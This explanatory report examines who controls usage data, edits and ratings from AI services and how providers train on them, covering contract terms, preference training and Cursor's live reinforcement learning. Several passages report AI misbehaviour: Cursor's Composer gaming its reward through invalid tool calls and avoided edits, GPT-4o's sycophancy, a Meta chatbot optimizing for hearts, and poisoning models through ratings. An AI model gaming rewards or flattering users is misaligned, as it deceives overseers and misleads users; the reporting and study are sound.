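# Who owns the usage data, feedback and corrections produced by users of AI services, and whether providers may learn from them

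## The records that use of an AI service creates, and the parties who want them

When people use an AI service, it keeps the text they type, the text the model returns, any rating or edit that follows, and technical logs of the exchange. These records make up usage data. Providers value it because it reveals failures that their own tests missed, and because they can train a model on it, which means using it to adjust the weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. Customers are often less keen on such uses, because the records may contain personal details, trade secrets and the judgement of experienced staff, and a model that learns from them may later serve a competitor. Contracts, published terms, data protection law and trade secret law each govern only part of this disagreement.

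A hypothetical insurer has 400 claims handlers, who each produce 30 letters a working day. An AI tool writes the first draft of every letter, or 12,000 drafts a day. The handlers edit a fifth of them, which produces 2,400 corrections a day and 528,000 in a year of 220 working days.

Four parties have a hand in those letters. The handler is the end user, the person who types. The insurer is the customer, because it signed the contract. A software vendor built the drafting tool and sells it to many insurers, which makes the vendor the provider. The vendor did not build the language model underneath; it pays a model developer, a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic, for the use of one. (Someone who opens ChatGPT in a browser deals with a single company in both roles.)

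Real insurers have reached this sort of scale. Fortune (2025) reported that all 14,000 claims investigators at the US insurer Allstate use a custom AI copilot, and that generative AI helps remove jargon from 50,000 customer messages a day. It is unclear how many of those messages start as machine drafts. Futurism's *Claim Denied* reports that a company spokesperson insisted that employees draft and send all the emails themselves and may choose to use AI tools to improve clarity. Allianz designed its Insurance Copilot for complex claims and then found staff using it to draft emails.

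The share of drafts that people edit is harder to estimate. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) covers 108 cases at a security operations center, a team that watches a company's network for attacks, where an AI assistant drafted the report that closes each case. Analysts kept the draft word for word in 35 cases and wrote 10 reports from scratch, which means they changed or replaced far more than a fifth of the drafts. But most of the changes were small. The median report reused 96.7% of its draft, and only 28 of the 108 reused less than three quarters. If claims letters resemble security reports, a fifth is a fair guess for substantive edits but too low for edits of any kind.

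### One letter and its five records

A policyholder writes to their insurer about a kitchen ceiling that is sagging below a leaking bathroom pipe. The handler opens the claim and presses a button to generate a draft reply.

The vendor's software assembles a prompt from the claim file, the policy wording, a line of instruction from the handler and the vendor's standing instructions about tone and layout. Anyone who reads the prompt learns the policyholder's name, address and loss, what the insurer expects to pay, and how the vendor steers the model. The policyholder, the insurer and the vendor therefore all have information to protect in the same record.

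The draft refuses the claim because the policy excludes gradual damage. It repeats facts from the file, so a copy of the draft is also a partial copy of the prompt. A reader can also learn from it that the model applies the exclusion too readily.

The handler deletes the refusal and asks for a plumber's report instead. After losing several disputes, this insurer stopped refusing leak claims as gradual damage until a plumber has examined the pipe, but the rule appears nowhere in the claim file. The edit therefore contains information that neither the vendor nor the model developer had, and it took no extra effort to produce. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) notes that users of writing and coding assistants fix a poor response because they need a good one, and the correction is logged as a by-product. Many edits contain much less information. In the security reports,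 the most common kind of edit did not change the analysis at all. The 9,600 drafts a day that the insurer's handlers leave unchanged are also informative, because the vendor can treat them as implicit feedback, which is a judgement inferred from behaviour.

The handler then clicks thumbs-down and types, "Don't refuse these without a plumber's report." The vendor could have guessed at this rule from a few hundred edits, but the handler has now stated it plainly enough for a product manager to act on. Comments this useful are scarce. *Feedback by Design* (2026) describes thumbs and short replies as sparse, noisy and mostly crude verdicts of accept or reject.

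Background telemetry records that the draft stayed open for six minutes, that the handler asked for one new version, and that the letter went out at 16:42. These records contain nothing about the ceiling, but over a month they show how fast each handler works and which kinds of claim slow the department down. Finer signals may be worth having as well. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026) collected 1,336 question-and-answer conversations from 59 paid online workers to study whether implicit feedback can bring a model closer to what its users want.

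In a typical arrangement, access to the five records would look roughly like this:

| Record | Handler | Insurer | Vendor | Model developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt with claim file | Sees the file, rarely the vendor's instructions | Has the file; has the full prompt only if the vendor exports it | Yes | Depends on where the model runs |
| Draft | Yes | Only if the tool saves it to the claim | Yes | Depends on where the model runs |
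| Edit | Yes | Has the final letter, perhaps not the changes | Yes | Only if the vendor passes it on |
| Thumbs-down and comment | Writes it, often cannot look it up later | Only if the vendor reports it | Yes | Only if the vendor passes it on |
| Telemetry | Rarely | Perhaps a dashboard | Yes | Its own technical logs |

The vendor sees more than any other party, including the insurer. The model developer usually doesn't see the handler's edit, because the handler makes it in the vendor's tool after the model has finished. But a handler who instead types "ask for a plumber's report and try again" sends the same knowledge back to the model in a new prompt.

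Rating a response can also let the provider keep and use more data than the user expects. Under the policy in Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, the company does not train on business customers' inputs and outputs by default. But when one of their users clicks the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, Anthropic stores the entire related conversation for up to five years, removes the link to the user's and customer's IDs, and may train on it. Under a policy like that, rating a claims letter would let the provider store and train on the policyholder's file too, if the file was part of the conversation.

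Few users can tell from the screen where their feedback goes. In *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026) inspected 40 popular products with AI features and found that 32 collected feedback. Most of the products didn't indicate who would see it, such as the company that built the underlying model, or what other data would be sent with it. Of the 13 eBay users they interviewed, only two mentioned that the form might send data they had not entered themselves. All the products were free, so paid business tools may give users clearer information.

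### Why "who owns it?" is three questions

The insurer's lawyer would learn more by asking the vendor who holds a copy of the handler's edit, who may use it and for what, and who can stop others from using it, than by asking who owns it. The vendor can sincerely answer that the insurer owns the edit and still handle it as before.

Experienced negotiators treat ownership as the easy part. Bridge, Costales and colleagues, in *Customer Contracting Toolkit for B2B AI Services*, a set of model clauses for companies that buy AI, report that providers almost always accept the customer's ownership of its input data. They warn counsel not to spend bargaining power there, because the real exposure lies in what the provider may do with the data. They draft for the customer's side, which gives their advice some weight: these are the lawyers one would expect to fight hardest for ownership. (What each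 party owns when the contract is silent is a separate legal matter.)

Who holds a copy can depend on a company that the insurer has never dealt with. Many vendors run models through Amazon Bedrock, where Amazon's cloud division, AWS, hosts models from several developers. In June 2026, according to InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026), anyone who wanted Anthropic's newest model there had to accept a setting that sent prompts and outputs to Anthropic for 30 days' retention and human review. For all earlier models on Bedrock, that data had stayed with AWS. AWS's *Data retention* page now states that AWS shares no content with model developers. For Fable 5 and its successors, AWS keeps prompts and outputs itself for up to 30 days, and its staff may review them. A vendor that built on Fable 5 in June would have given Anthropic copies of claim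 files, and a few months later would have given them to Amazon instead, with no change to its contract with the insurer.

The question of use needs the most care, because a provider can do at least five different things with the same record.

- It can run the service. The model has to read the claim file to write the letter, and the tool has to save the draft if the handler wants to come back to it after lunch. OpenAI, in the documentation for its API (the channel through which other companies' software reaches its models), labels data that it stores for this purpose "application state".
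- It can monitor for abuse. OpenAI keeps logs for this purpose for up to 30 days by default, and they may include prompts and responses. Anthropic keeps prompts and outputs of its most capable models for at least 30 days by default, on the reasoning in Anthropic's *Covered Models* that some misuse only becomes visible across many requests. It has begun to offer an alternative in which the customer holds the monitoring data in its own cloud.
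- It can do product analytics, which mostly means counting: how many drafts handlers reject, which letter types take longest. Telemetry is often enough for this. OpenAI classes analytics and usage statistics without customer content as "system data", and a customer that pays to keep its content in one region gets no such promise for system data.
- It can evaluate. The vendor might take 500 old claims, have a new model draft the letters again, and compare the results with what the handlers finally sent. No weights change. Still, the vendor will pick the model that does best on this insurer's cases, and every other customer gets that model too.
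- It can train, so that the handlers' corrections alter the weights themselves.

Contracts often cover several of these uses with the phrase "service improvement". An insurer that agrees to it with dashboards in mind may also have agreed to evaluation or training. Bridge and colleagues avoid this problem in their opening draft by separately naming the uses they ban, which are training, fine-tuning, validating, benchmarking and evaluating. The ban also covers data that the provider has anonymized. The draft still allows the provider to use data only to run the service for that customer, do fine-tuning that the customer requests in writing for itself alone, obey the law, and deal with security incidents, abuse and operational problems.

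The parties also differ in their power to stop others from using the records. The insurer can enforce its contract with the vendor, but it has no contract with the model developer, so it depends on whatever terms the vendor obtained. A setting is sometimes more effective than a contract clause. On Anthropic's Team and Enterprise plans, for example, the customer's account owner can switch off the rating button for everyone. The handler's only real power is to not use the button. The insurer loses much of its power after training, since the vendor can delete the claim file and keep the model that learned from it. Bridge and colleagues tell lawyers to assume that data stays in a model permanently once it is there.

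### What the provider wants and what the customer fears

The vendor's interest is easy to sympathize with. Its own testers would probably never have thought of the ceiling claim, and without the handler's correction it may go on shipping a tool that wrongly refuses such claims. Frik and colleagues describe user feedback as a cheap supplement to companies' limited capacity for testing, and they note that EU law requires monitoring after release for high-risk AI systems. When Anthropic asked consumers for permission to train on their chats, its *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) promised more accurate detection of harmful content, fewer false alarms over harmless conversations, and better coding, analysis and reasoning. The document is promotional and gives no figures, but improvement in these areas is plausible. Some of the benefit returns to the people who supplied the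 data, such as the handler, who would like to stop fixing the same mistake.

The insurer worries that if the vendor trains on the plumber rule, rival insurers that use the same vendor will get a tool that applies it, without having to lose the disputes from which the insurer learned it. Brown (2026), in *Customer data for AI use*, calls it a "knowledge leak" when competitors benefit from what a shared system learned from a company's records without ever seeing those records. Removing names does little to prevent this, because the names aren't what makes the records valuable. Brown argues that as value moves away from individual records, who owns the data becomes less important than what the system may learn.

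Brown argues from a hypothetical manufacturer, and a rival would learn very little from one letter about one ceiling. The worry becomes more serious with volume, since 528,000 corrections a year could come close to a written account of how the insurer handles claims. Some large companies already limit which models their staff may use, and for which tasks, because of this worry, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia, Palantir, and others restrict advanced AI model usage over privacy concerns*, which relays reporting by The Information from September 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic responded that they do not train on enterprise customers' data by default. Both do collect metadata about those customers' use, and customers complained that they could not tell what it included.

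Many customers want a tool that learns from their use, but they also want secrecy. *Drawing the Lines* (2025), by lawyers at Greenberg Traurig in the National Law Review, observes that a platform's ability to improve with use may be what attracted a customer, who may then try to keep the improved version from its competitors. The insurer in the example would welcome a tool that stopped refusing leak claims by next month, but would prefer that the improvement happened in its own copy.

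## How providers learn from ratings, acceptances and corrections

The vendor in the insurance example could train a separate copy of the model for each insurer, or one shared model for all of them. The steps are much the same either way. First, software in the drafting tool records what the handler did and sends the record to the vendor's servers. Such records can cover a lot. GitHub, whose Copilot assistant suggests code to programmers, says the data it may use for training includes accepted and modified suggestions, the code around the cursor, comments, file names, navigation patterns and thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings.

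Many of these records contain nothing useful to learn from, so the vendor has to sort them, probably using another language model. The sorting is error-prone. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, asked GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to mark the messages in real chats that contained feedback on the previous answer. In just over 100 conversations that they had also labelled by hand, the model identified about 36% of the feedback. Newer models presumably do better.

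Some feedback is right for the user who gives it but wrong for others. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, give the example of a user who asks for a pasta recipe and later adds that it should be vegan. They had a model judge whether each piece of negative feedback from real conversations should apply to every future user with the same question, and the model judged that only 47.9% should. A careful vendor that trains a shared model would want to filter out the plumber rule, since other insurers may never have adopted it. But the edit doesn't show that the rule is one company's policy, so a filter may classify it as a general improvement.

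The vendor should also remove names, addresses and policy numbers, or replace them with placeholders. Outsiders cannot easily tell how thoroughly providers do this. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, has published two unusually detailed accounts of how it trains on its users' behaviour, and neither describes such a step.

### How an edit changes the weights

What remains is a prompt, the draft that refused the ceiling claim, and the letter that the handler sent. The vendor can treat the two texts as a preference pair, in which the edited letter is the better answer to the prompt. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* feeds such pairs to a common training method called direct preference optimization (DPO). Training tries to reduce a number called the loss, which for one pair is

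loss = −log σ( β · [ log( π(y′ | x) / π₀(y′ | x) ) − log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ) ] )

Here x is the prompt, y the draft and y′ the edited letter. π(y | x) is the probability that the model being trained would write y in response to x, and π₀(y | x) is the same probability before training began. The function σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. The vendor chooses the constant β, and a larger β makes the loss level off sooner, which keeps the model closer to where it started. The loss falls when training raises the probability of the edited letter relative to that of the draft.

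At the start both ratios are 1, so their logarithms are 0 and the loss is −log ½, or about 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the edited letter and halves that of the draft, with β at 0.1, the loss drops to about 0.63. For each batch of pairs, the training software calculates small changes to the weights that would reduce the loss, then makes them.

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the probability of a letter is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The tokens before the handler's first change are the same in both texts, so their probabilities cancel. The update therefore concentrates on that change and the text after it. When the handler leaves a draft alone, y and y′ are identical and the whole expression cancels, so the provider can't use this method to learn from the 9,600 unedited drafts a day.

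The vendor can also use those drafts to train the model to imitate the final letters, edited or not. Or it can measure how much each handler changed, counting an untouched draft as zero, and train the model to reduce that amount. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* compared imitation with training on preference pairs, using a language model to play the user. When the simulated user edited thoroughly, its changes to emails came to 51% of the draft's length before any training, 42% after imitation and 34% after training on pairs. For summaries, imitation did better than pairs. The changes came to 95% before any training, 54% after imitation, 108% after training on pairs and 21% after a combination of the two. Having many corrections therefore doesn't guarantee a better product, and a vendor may have to try several training methods to get one.

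Edits seem to carry more information than a choice between two answers. *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025) broke revisions of annotated responses into steps that each fixed one highlighted passage. This produced 1,303 preference pairs from material that would otherwise have given 277, and training on them worked better than training on ordinary A/B choices.

A thumbs-down rates a single response, with no second response to compare it to. Some methods train the main model directly on these ratings. Others first train a separate reward model to predict how users would rate any response, then train the main model to score well on it. In that case, the users' data changes the reward model's weights, while the main model learns only from the scores. A contract that bans training "the model" on customer data should make clear whether it covers both models.

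Before release, the provider checks that the updated model hasn't become worse at something else. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes fixed sets of test questions, trials by in-house experts and safety tests. The company then runs an A/B test, giving the new model to a small number of users and comparing their ratings and usage with those of other users.

### Cursor's two live systems

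Cursor runs this whole cycle several times a day. Its Tab feature suggests a programmer's next edit, which the programmer accepts by pressing the Tab key. The model handles over 400 million requests a day, according to Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*. Wrong suggestions break the programmer's concentration, so the model also has to learn when not to make one.

Cursor trains it by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries different actions and training makes the ones that earn a high reward more likely. In a simplified version of the company's scheme, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the average reward for showing a suggestion is

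0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

This is positive only when p is above 25%, so a model that maximizes its reward will make no suggestion below that threshold. Cursor could move the threshold by changing the rewards. For example, rewards of 0.5 for acceptance and −0.5 for rejection would raise it to 50%. Cursor's actual reward also accounts for the size of a suggestion and for jumps to other places in the code.

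The new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If the 28% is a relative increase, the number of accepted suggestions per request stayed about the same (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), so programmers got roughly as much useful help with fewer interruptions.

This kind of training needs a steady supply of new data because the mathematics is valid only for suggestions that the current model made. Each update therefore makes the previous batch out of date. Cursor needed 1.5 to 2 hours to roll out a new version and collect the data for the next step. For a provider that trains this way, permission to keep learning from new logs matters much more than an archive of old ones.

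Composer, Cursor's other system, is an agent that reads files, runs commands and edits code over many steps. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a training cycle that takes about five hours and starts with billions of tokens from users' sessions. Cursor turns users' responses into rewards, adjusts all the model's weights, runs the updated model through its test suites and releases it if nothing has become significantly worse. In A/B tests on Composer 1.5, the agent's edits persisted in the code 2.28% more, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and latency fell by 10.3%. Cursor gives no margins of error and does not say how many users took part, so the two smaller figures deserve some caution.

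Cursor also reports two cases of reward hacking, where a model earns reward without doing what its trainers wanted. Composer often has to call tools, for instance to read a file, and Cursor at first discarded any example with an invalid call. The model learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because it then avoided the penalty. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures. In the second case, part of the reward depended on the model's edits, and the model began to ask clarifying questions instead of attempting risky edits, because it could not lose points for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed that the rate of edits was falling and changed the reward.

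Similarly, if the vendor of a claims tool rewards drafts that handlers send unchanged, the model may learn to write bland letters that commit the insurer to nothing.

GitHub offers less evidence. When it announced that it would train on individual users' interactions unless they opted out, it said that a year of using data from Microsoft employees had brought "increased acceptance rates in multiple languages". It gave no figures or baseline, did not name the languages, and did not say whether programmers later kept the code they had accepted. The result makes it plausible that real usage data helps, and it shows that a large company can get some of this benefit from its own staff.

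### Learning from conversation

A coding assistant can record whether a programmer accepts its suggestion. Chat users mostly just type another message, and researchers disagree about how much a model can learn from those messages.

*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method for learning from these messages without any ratings or edits. Suppose the handler reads the refusal and types "ask for a plumber's report and try again". The training software shows the model that message alongside the original prompt and recalculates how likely each token of the refusal would have been. It then trains the model to make the tokens that became less likely rarer in future responses, and those that became more likely more common. The method works because models are already good at responding to a complaint once they have seen it.

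Training four small models on 14,000 real conversations produced mostly modest gains. Qwen3-8B rose from 49.3 to 51.9 on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, and from 83.9 to 85.0 on a test of following instructions. The smaller Qwen3-4B gained more on AlpacaEval (37.9 to 46.1) but fell from 9.0 to 7.8 on hard maths and coding prompts.

Liu and colleagues got worse results. They had GPT-4o-mini replace answers that users had complained about, either using the complaint or starting from scratch, and then trained two older models on the new answers. With real chats from a free ChatGPT-style service, training on answers that took the complaints into account improved one of these models, Vicuna-7B, from 6.09 to 6.86 on a benchmark of short questions. On a benchmark of longer and harder questions, its score fell from 26.0 to 23.4. Training it on new answers to randomly chosen prompts, without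 any feedback, raised its score on the harder benchmark to 28.7. Praise was even less reliable than complaints, because some users praised the model for complying with requests it should have refused.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues replied that the feedback is useful and the grading is at fault. They asked models to improve answers from real conversations, with and without the user's feedback. A larger model fixed the problem in 70% of cases without the feedback and 89% with it, and a smaller model went from 26% to 53%. But in cases where only the version with feedback fixed the problem, an AI judge preferred that version only 34% of the time for the larger model and 54% for the smaller. This may explain part of Liu and colleagues' disappointing results, since GPT-4 graded both of their benchmarks.

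The reply has its own weaknesses. An AI judge also decided whether each problem was fixed, and on the real conversations it agreed only weakly with human checkers. More importantly, the experiment involved no training. It shows that feedback helps a model fix its current answer, which is easier than changing the model's weights so that the next user gets a better answer.

A reasonable reading is that conversations contain useful lessons, that simple methods miss many of them, and that a good share of them are specific to individual users. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) is consistent with this reading. Its method draws on each user's long-term history, and the paper reports clear gains when results are measured user by user. If the same is true of companies, the insurer's wish for its own copy of the tool to improve is technically sensible as well as commercially convenient.

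### When users' approval misleads

A model trained to win users' approval may not serve them well. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, using Meta's chatbot, where users can attach a heart to a message. Only about 0.1% of messages get one. The Meta researchers built a reward model to predict hearts and combined its score with scores for helpfulness and safety. In a live test with at least a million prompts per version, the version with the most weight on hearts received 28% more of them, or about 128 per 100,000 messages instead of 100. Its helpfulness score fell by 16%. A version with less weight on hearts received 9.7% more of them, and its helpfulness score fell by 4%.

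Much of the gain came from tone. The model's responses became more cheerful, and because users often leave a heart at the end of a pleasant chat, it also learned to include goodbyes. The share of responses containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, and in some conversations the word appeared in every response. The reward model was poor at distinguishing true answers from false ones, and it sometimes gave correct refusals lower scores. This second flaw matters to insurers, who have to refuse some claims. If policyholders rated the claims letters, a model trained on their ratings would become more likely to approve payment.

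The same study looked at ten versions of the chatbot that Meta had not trained to earn hearts. The reward model's scores for these versions correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts that followed in live tests. A safer way to use ratings is therefore to decide which model to release, without training that model on them.

The best-known failure of this kind happened at OpenAI in April 2025. An update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, made it sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI completed the release on 25 April and began to withdraw it three days later. The update had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data. OpenAI's early assessment was that these changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.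 It thought the ratings had probably amplified the shift because users sometimes favour agreeable answers, but it did not isolate how much they contributed. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

The safeguards failed for a related reason. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, and it released the new version because users in the A/B test seemed to like it. That test measured ratings, among other things, so it was poorly suited to detecting a model that had learned to please raters. OpenAI has since said that it will block a release over behaviour problems even when the A/B results look good.

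Users might also do harm deliberately. In *LLM Hypnosis* (2025), Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues showed that a user could plant false facts, fake financial news and insecure coding patterns in a model using only prompts and ratings, and that these then appeared in answers to other people. Scores for general ability barely changed, so ordinary regression tests would probably miss the problem.

Hillel and colleagues worked with small models, and in their main tests a tenth of the 2,000 training examples were malicious. No single user could supply a tenth of ChatGPT's ratings, but 200 votes could easily be a tenth of the ratings in a specialist business tool. Hillel and colleagues also cite research suggesting that the number of bad examples matters more than their share. Defending against this reduces users' privacy, because a vendor that wants to spot one account casting hundreds of odd votes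 has to keep votes linked to accounts, at least until it has checked them.

### What can replace customers' data

Many improvements need no customer data. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), for example, describes how the company started from Kimi K2.5, an existing model, trained it further on a large body of code, and then used reinforcement learning on coding tasks in simulated sessions. Composer 2 scored 61.3 on Cursor's internal benchmark, up from 44.2 for Composer 1.5 and 36.0 for the unmodified Kimi model. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* credits the next version's gains to more training, more complex simulated environments and new learning methods. The 17-point gain over Composer 1.5 can't be compared directly with the 2% and 3% gains from live feedback because the scales differ, but simulation probably produced most of the improvement in general skill. Customers' records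 may still have helped indirectly, because Cursor chose a mix of training tasks to match the most common uses of its product.

A stronger model can also take the place of users. On Liu and colleagues' harder benchmark, fresh answers from a better model beat answers that used real complaints. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a small-scale imitation of Cursor's Tab training, with an AI judge in place of programmers. The score of a model with 1.5 billion parameters rose from 4.5 to 6.9 out of 10, beating a related model more than twenty times its size. An AI judge also produced that score, so some of the gain may come from matching what the judge rewards rather than from better suggestions.

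Paid raters can tell whether a letter is clear, polite and consistent with the policy wording, and Meta's researchers relied on annotators for their helpfulness and safety scores. Simulated users are even cheaper. *UserRL* (2025) trained agents against language models that played users, and found that the resulting skills carried over to real people in some evaluations. But Jackson and colleagues argue that a computer is much easier to simulate than the person using it, and that any model of the user introduces errors that real users would not.

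Feedback also becomes less necessary as models improve. In a second experiment, Don-Yehiya and colleagues planted errors in good answers and asked models to fix them. Feedback raised the smaller model's success rate from 42.7% to 77.9%. The larger model's rate rose less, from 86.3% to 95.6%, because it found most of the errors without feedback.

Two kinds of improvement are hard to make without data from customers. One depends on knowing how people behave while they work, such as when a programmer would rather see no suggestion. A provider's own staff can supply some of this data if they do the same job as the customers, as GitHub's staff did. A vendor of insurance claims software can't rely on its staff in this way because they don't handle claims.

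The other depends on facts that only the customer knows. No paid rater, simulated handler or stronger model would come up with the plumber rule, because the insurer learned it from disputes that nobody else saw. The vendor doesn't have to train on the rule for the tool to follow it, though. The insurer could write it into the tool's instructions for its own account, and the next leak letter would include a request for a plumber's report.

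## Finding out which published terms apply and what they allow

An insurance claims handler who needs to draft a letter about a ceiling claim can use the insurer's AI tool, which is covered by the contract the insurer signed, or paste the claim into a personal ChatGPT account, where OpenAI may train on the conversation unless the handler has turned that off. Both may use the same model, and little on the screen shows that different terms apply.

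The first step in finding out whether a provider may train on a record is to identify the type of account, because most of the other answers depend on it. The next steps are to find the contract for that type of account, look up the default setting for training, and check which uses are still allowed after an opt-out, how long the provider keeps the records, and how much notice it must give before changing the rules. It helps to save a dated copy of every page, since providers edit them often.

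### The account and its contract

Some paid plans are still personal plans, including ChatGPT Plus and Pro and Claude Pro and Max. Anthropic applies its consumer terms even to Claude Code, its tool for programmers, when someone uses it through a Pro or Max subscription. If the same programmer uses the model through the API, the commercial terms apply. OpenAI's business commitments cover ChatGPT Business, Enterprise, Edu, Healthcare and Teachers, and its API. A small firm that buys five ChatGPT Plus subscriptions for its staff therefore gets the consumer default for training.

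The contract for a personal ChatGPT account is OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), or OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use* for people who live in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the UK. Business customers accept the OpenAI Services Agreement instead. OpenAI's *Service terms* add rules for particular features to either contract and prevail where the two conflict. The version of 13 November 2026 excludes OpenAI Academy, a free learning site, from the business agreement, even for an employee who signs in with a work account. Data that ChatGPT passes to a connected outside app falls under that app's terms.

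Readers can easily match a product with the wrong document. For *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (Treude, 2026), two researchers read 14 documents that govern nine AI coding tools, using the versions online on 12 February 2026. The study lists OpenAI's *Terms of Use* under "ChatGPT & API" and quotes the company's right to use content to improve its services. But those terms don't cover the API, which falls under OpenAI's business agreement. A developer who relied on the comparison could wrongly conclude that OpenAI trains on API traffic by default.

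The study is more useful for comparing the tools. Replit, which lets people build and publish apps, may train language models on the content of apps that users make public. JetBrains distinguishes the customer's inputs from aggregated, anonymized data about how people use its assistant. This is roughly the distinction between content and telemetry, and a customer who objects to training on content may not mind training on telemetry.

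### Defaults for personal and business accounts

The rows for Google's Gemini, Microsoft's Copilot assistant and the Chinese service DeepSeek in the table below rely on *Terms of (Ab)Use* (Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026). The paper uses 59 questions to examine the terms of six consumer services: these three, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral's Le Chat. It covers 21 documents, in the versions online on 6 November 2025. Those versions are a year old, so anyone who depends on the Gemini, Copilot or DeepSeek rows should check them against the current terms. The study left out enterprise services, so business customers of Google, Microsoft and DeepSeek need to consult their own contracts.

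| Service and date of terms | Personal accounts | Uses that survive an opt-out | Business accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, November 2026 | Training on by default for ChatGPT Free, Plus and Pro | Rated conversations; "Daybreak" security sessions | No training by default for ChatGPT Business, Enterprise, Edu and Healthcare, or for the API |
| Anthropic, August 2026 | Training on unless the user declines, for Claude Free, Pro and Max | Rated conversations; conversations flagged for safety | No training by default for Claude for Work, Education and Government, or for the API; rated conversations are an exception |
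| GitHub Copilot, April 2026 | Training on by default for Free, Pro and Pro+ | None announced | Business and Enterprise excluded |
| Microsoft Copilot, November 2025 | Training on by default | None in the terms | Outside the study |
| Google Gemini, November 2025 | Nothing about training in the terms; see the privacy policy | None in the terms | Outside the study |
| DeepSeek, November 2025 | Training on by default | None in the terms | Outside the study |

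"None in the terms" is weak evidence that a provider has no surviving uses. Pandit and colleagues recorded none for ChatGPT either, because they read only documents that form part of the contract, and OpenAI describes its exception for rated conversations on its help pages. Microsoft, Google or DeepSeek could have a similar exception in documents the study didn't cover. Google's terms did not even mention training, but Pandit and colleagues note that earlier researchers had found both the training and the opt-out in Google's privacy policy.

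Finding the right text took some persistence. The link to Copilot's terms led to a marketing page, and a supposed link to specific terms for Gemini led back to the general ones. The text was also hard to read. Two people answered the questions for each service, after practising on these contracts with a shared list of questions. In 86 cases, about a quarter of all the answers, they disagreed or one missed something the other had found. A company with a lot at stake should probably have two people read the terms separately.

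The study also found differences that matter more to some users than training does. Only Microsoft indicated in its terms that it might use inputs and outputs for advertising. DeepSeek applied Chinese law wherever the user lived.

An opt-out may also involve more than one setting. OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT* describes a main setting, "Improve the model for everyone", which carries over between web and mobile for signed-in users. Someone who uses ChatGPT without signing in has to turn it off in each browser. Voice mode has its own control. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has another, "Include environments", which controls whether OpenAI may train on extra context from the programmer's working environment. Neither the main setting nor a request through OpenAI's privacy portal changes the Codex setting, so a programmer can believe they have opted out while it is still on.

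### How Anthropic and GitHub changed their defaults

*Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (Wheeler, 2025) reports that until August 2025, Anthropic trained on consumers' chats only if they had switched training on. On 28 August, Anthropic announced that new users would choose whether to allow training when they signed up, and existing users would choose in a pop-up. The Verge's report, which the site techyes reposted, describes a large "Accept" button and a smaller switch for training, already set to "On".

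Anthropic presented this as giving users a choice, and they did have to choose before they could keep using Claude after the deadline. But anyone who clicked "Accept" without noticing the switch also agreed to training. In practice, training was an opt-out default, although a much more visible one than a setting that a company changes in the background.

In mid-September, Goldfarb's *Updates to Anthropic’s Claude AI Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025), a law firm's client note, gave the deadline as 28 September. Anthropic's announcement now gives 8 October, but it is still dated 28 August and doesn't mention the change. The extra ten days harmed nobody, but a user who later needed to prove what Anthropic had promised in August would want a copy of the announcement saved in August.

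The new terms covered new chats and coding sessions, as well as old ones that the user resumed. Resuming an old conversation probably brought its earlier messages under the new terms too, because Anthropic's training data can include the entire conversation. Retention rose from 30 days to five years for users who allowed training and stayed at 30 days for those who declined. The commercial services kept their old terms, including for customers who used Claude through Amazon Bedrock or Google's Vertex AI.

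From 24 April 2026, GitHub could train on interactions from Copilot's Free, Pro and Pro+ plans unless the user opted out. Copilot Business and Enterprise stayed exempt. Unlike Anthropic, GitHub did not force users to choose, so those who did nothing were included. Users who had earlier told GitHub not to collect such data for product improvement remained opted out. Students and teachers who get the Pro plan free were also exempt, according to heise online's *Only with opt-out*.

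Only a repository's owner and the people they invite can open a private repository. GitHub promised not to train on the contents of private repositories "at rest", and said it chose the phrase deliberately. Suppose a programmer on a Pro plan keeps a pricing formula in a private repository. GitHub will not train on the stored file. But when the programmer opens it and asks Copilot to fix a bug, Copilot sends the model the code around the cursor, and GitHub may train on that copy. Over months of daily work, those snippets could add up to a good part of the repository.

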